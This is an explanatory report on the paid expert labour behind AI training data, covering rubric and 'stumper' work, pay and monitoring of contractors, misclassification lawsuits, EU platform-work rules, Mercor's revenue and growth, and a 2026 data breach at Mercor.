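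*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It reports that training on ordinary ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception because code could be tested automatically. Other professions lacked such tests, so developers began paying experts to write rubrics.

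The vendors now advertise for lawyers, bankers and engineers, as well as chefs, archivists, police sergeants and experts in North American teenage humour. Journalists do this work too. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes much of it as editorial, because it involves judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

One worker may write a rubric, another grade it, and a third write the ideal answer, sometimes including every step of the reasoning. Developers often want rubrics only for requests that their models still fail, so vendors also pay for "stumpers", tasks that the model fails. One worker found it very hard to stump models with requests for inventory dashboards.

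The most elaborate projects build a fictional workplace. A team of consultants or lawyers receives email accounts and calendars and spends days producing a hundred or more documents for an invented business, such as a mining company considering whether to build data centres. A second team uses the documents to set tasks that a model cannot complete, then writes the answers and the rubrics for grading responses. Both teams do little of the older work of rating model outputs.

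Vendors' counts of their experts can far exceed the number working at any one time. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network. But when Dzieza was reporting, Mercor said about 30,000 worked in a typical week. Even if that number has since tripled, fewer than 2% of the network would be working in any one week.

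### What the work pays

Most published pay rates come from advertisements and may differ from what workers earn. The table combines Dzieza's reporting, an offer that Futurism describes, and rates from Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes a November 2025 Bloomberg article.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Advertised or paid |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, through Mercor | 21, later 16 | Paid |
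| Contract roles at Mercor, from medical secretary to film director | 20 to 185 | Advertised |
| Copywriting for Mercor | 45 and up | Advertised |
| A philosophy role at Mercor | 55 | Advertised |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists at Surge AI | Up to 1,000 | Advertised |

Some people are paid well, including a playwright Dzieza spoke to who was earning $10,000 a month. But the highest advertised rates are a poor guide to what most people receive, because nobody has published how many hours vendors buy at each rate.

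An hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time. Someone who works 12 paid hours at $45 and spends another 12 waiting for tasks earns $22.50 an hour overall. Target times can also lead to unpaid work. One retail expert's target for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If the task still takes eight hours and the rate is $40 an hour, a worker who stops the clock at the latest target, as some do to avoid losing the job, earns $140 instead of $320, or $17.50 an hour.

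### Working conditions

A woman Dzieza calls Katya joined Mercor after AI had taken over much of her work in content marketing. She enjoyed her first project and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On her next project, managers announced new tasks in the group chat, and hundreds of people rushed to finish them before they ran out. She began leaving meals when her phone made a sound.

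Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that projects became more demanding over time while the pay and the time allowed went down. Software called Insightful recorded what they did on their computers, and Mercor could deduct time it classed as unproductive. A television producer started switching Insightful off and working unpaid, because colleagues who admitted to going over the target time had disappeared the next day.

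The clearest case is the project for Meta, which Mercor ended early in November 2025. It told the roughly 5,000 people affected, then invited them to a new project called Nova, where the work was identical but the pay fell from $21 to $16 an hour. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at the new rate.

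Workers can be dismissed without being told. Those at Surge AI use the term "the dash of death" for logging in and finding that their dashboard has no tasks and the support button no longer works.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is contract work, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Vendors say they need the monitoring to count hours accurately and to stop workers from secretly using AI.

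Thirty interviews are not a random sample, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. But people inside the vendors gave Dzieza much the same account of why the work stops and starts. A developer that finds its model is weak at chemistry, for example, orders data from chemists. After each batch it pauses the project to see whether the model has improved, and may then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original price no longer covers them, so the vendor cuts pay or hurries the workers. Ordering in batches helps the developer avoid waste but leaves the workers without a steady income. Because they are contractors, the vendor can keep more of them waiting than it needs without paying them.

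Pressure on workers can also damage the data. The retail expert eventually turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to write a request that they could not answer. The expert then had another chatbot make the request sound human, so the developer didn't get the human expertise it was paying for.

Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, which found that about 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills last year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance such as food stamps. The study does not separate the effects of the work from those of a poor job market, and many people take this work because they have lost better jobs.

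### Lawsuits, organising and new rules

The main legal dispute is over whether these workers are really independent contractors. Employees in the United States have rights to a minimum wage and overtime that contractors lack. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things:

1. The worker is free from the company's control.
2. The work lies outside the company's usual business.
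3. The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition looks especially difficult for a vendor whose whole business is selling annotators' work. Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI, sued the company in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its estimates, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. A court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether the workers were employees.

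Mercor faced three similar class actions in the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026, and Surge AI has faced one too. Another followed against Mercor in a federal court in Texas in May. In June, Morse (2026) reported in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* that Mercor had asked the judge to send the case to arbitration. Arbitration is private and often requires workers to bring claims individually, so if Mercor wins this request, the question of the workers' employment status could stay out of court.

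A company can also close before legal claims against it are resolved. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that Sama had told its creditors it was closing down and selling its assets. There may be little money left for people with claims against Sama.

Workers have had limited success in organising. In May 2023 about 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated or labelled material for ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok voted to form a union, according to TIME. Confidentiality agreements are a serious obstacle elsewhere. Mercor contractors might not know who the client is, and they are not allowed to name it even to colleagues. When Mercor moved people to Nova, it removed most chat channels and private messaging. Some workers set up unofficial forums instead. Matthew McMullen, a data industry executive, told Dzieza that secrecy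 also holds down pay, because workers cannot cite their experience when asking for more.

Uber drivers faced a similar dispute over their status, but Uber needs drivers where its customers are, while a data vendor facing stricter rules in California can recruit in another state or country. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests that workers may need union-like organisations that own data collectively, so that vendors can't make sellers compete against one another.

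The European Union has gone furthest with general rules. Its Platform Work Directive (2024) gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its protections into national law. National law must treat people as employees if a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A person, not software, must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery. It therefore probably applies to data vendors that use software to manage freelancers in the EU, but it does not protect people who do the same work in Kenya.

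### How much developers spend

Mercor's finances give the best recent view of the market. In *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies* (2026), The Information reported from the company's financial documents that gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

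Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to contractors. Qiezi (2026), summarising the full article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractor pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

According to the Bloomberg article, Mercor was paying its professionals more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, or about $550 million a year. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $760 million a year by the end of 2025, so contractors would have received about 72% of it.

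Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or nearly $16 million a week over the half-year. If 30,000 people shared that each week, they received about $520 each on average, equivalent to 13 hours of paid work at $40 an hour. This is a rough estimate because the number of workers probably changed during the period, but it suggests that for many people the work is part-time at best.

Sacra's estimates indicate extremely fast growth. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so in a growing company it is higher than what customers paid over the past twelve months.

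| Date | Mercor's annualised gross revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million |
| End of 2025 | $760 million |
| June 2026 | $2 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion |

Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has grown in the same way. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, The Information reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose to nearly $1 billion from $550 million in January. *The Invisible Labor of AI*, The Verge's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, mentions an estimated cost of $10 billion a year for the industry as a whole. The sentence could refer to Mercor alone, but $10 billion is several times that company's revenue.

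On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. The round included a sale of employees' shares, so not all of the money went to the business. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, notes that Mercor named no lead investor and did not disclose how much went to employees.

Investors are betting partly that Mercor will attract new customers. Mercor expects model makers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030 as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries, according to Qiezi. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients. Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 56% in 2030, which would require paying contractors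 a smaller share of revenue, perhaps by selling more software and ready-made data.

Two interruptions in supply give some idea of how much model developers depend on Mercor, or on human work in general. The 91% figure measures only how much Mercor depends on the developers.

### When supply stops

In June 2025, Meta invested roughly $14 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Scale's other customers then had to consider what Meta, a competitor, might learn from their orders. The instructions and tasks a vendor handles can reveal which skills a developer is working on and how it trains them. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Many other laboratories also stopped working with Scale, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, and Mercor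 was among the vendors that benefited.

Developers could leave a vendor because others offered the same kind of labour. Freelancers often sign up with several companies at once, so a developer that changes vendor may hire some of the same people. It still has to agree on new instructions and repeat calibration, and it may have to wait for a slot with the new vendor.

In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor's data by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach exposed personal information and possibly details of how leading developers train their models. OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. Meta suspended all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After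 Data Breach* (2026). It had not resumed the work by late July.

The data exposure at Mercor also harmed workers. At least seven class actions followed within weeks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The exposed data allegedly included recorded job interviews, face scans and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor held such material because it interviewed people by video and monitored them while they worked.

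Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta as a customer. By July, it was reporting annualised revenue of $2 billion, according to Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*.

Meta also kept using human labels. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that the company had drafted some of its own engineers to label data. The engineers were furious, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". The move may have had nothing to do with the suspension of Mercor, but Meta must value its engineers' judgements highly to put such well-paid staff on labelling.

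In both cases, developers replaced the vendor and kept using people. The harm from an interruption also depends on what the developer was buying. Comparisons become outdated during a pause of several months, but a rubric for a difficult legal task is still usable when work resumes, unless models have since learned to do the task.

### Whether spending proves necessity

"AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it," Foody writes in Mercor's funding announcement. Mercor profits when customers believe this, as do Scale AI and Surge AI, so the statement carries little weight by itself. The customers' behaviour is better evidence. They have reason to cut costs, they know how cheap AI labels are, and they often test one batch before ordering the next. The leading developers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on human data in half a year, and they would probably have noticed before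 spending that much if it did nothing for their models.

But a purchase shows only that the buyer expects an improvement worth the price. Suppose a model drafts acceptable contracts 70% of the time, and $5 million of lawyers' work would raise this to 75%. A developer might pay because customers will choose the better model, but the chance to improve the model doesn't make it any less usable at 70%. Competition can therefore push spending up even when every developer already has a good product.

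Some of the spending is also speculative. Vendors told Dzieza that developers are sometimes unsure what data they need. The vendors' revenue includes the wasted millions in Lambert's account as well as spending on data that worked. It also combines spending on training with spending on testing, which a developer would have to do even if it trained its model entirely on AI feedback.

Amazon trained Rufus-Air without new human data, which is a direct test of how much developers depend on it. The model was competitive, although it used labels and problems that people had produced earlier. This result is compatible with Mercor's revenue if existing human work is enough for a good general assistant and developers pay for new work on skills their models still lack.

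Mercor is preparing to change what it sells. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a company that builds copies of business software in which AI agents can practise. Agents can learn there by trial and error, with fewer people judging each attempt. Mercor says human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law, though again it has an interest in saying so.

Demand for a skill can end quickly. A man with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for about a year. In late 2025 the models began to find the right papers on even the most obscure theories and Indigenous languages he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. The project closed, and when he looked for another, the vendors wanted doctors, teachers and human-resources managers.
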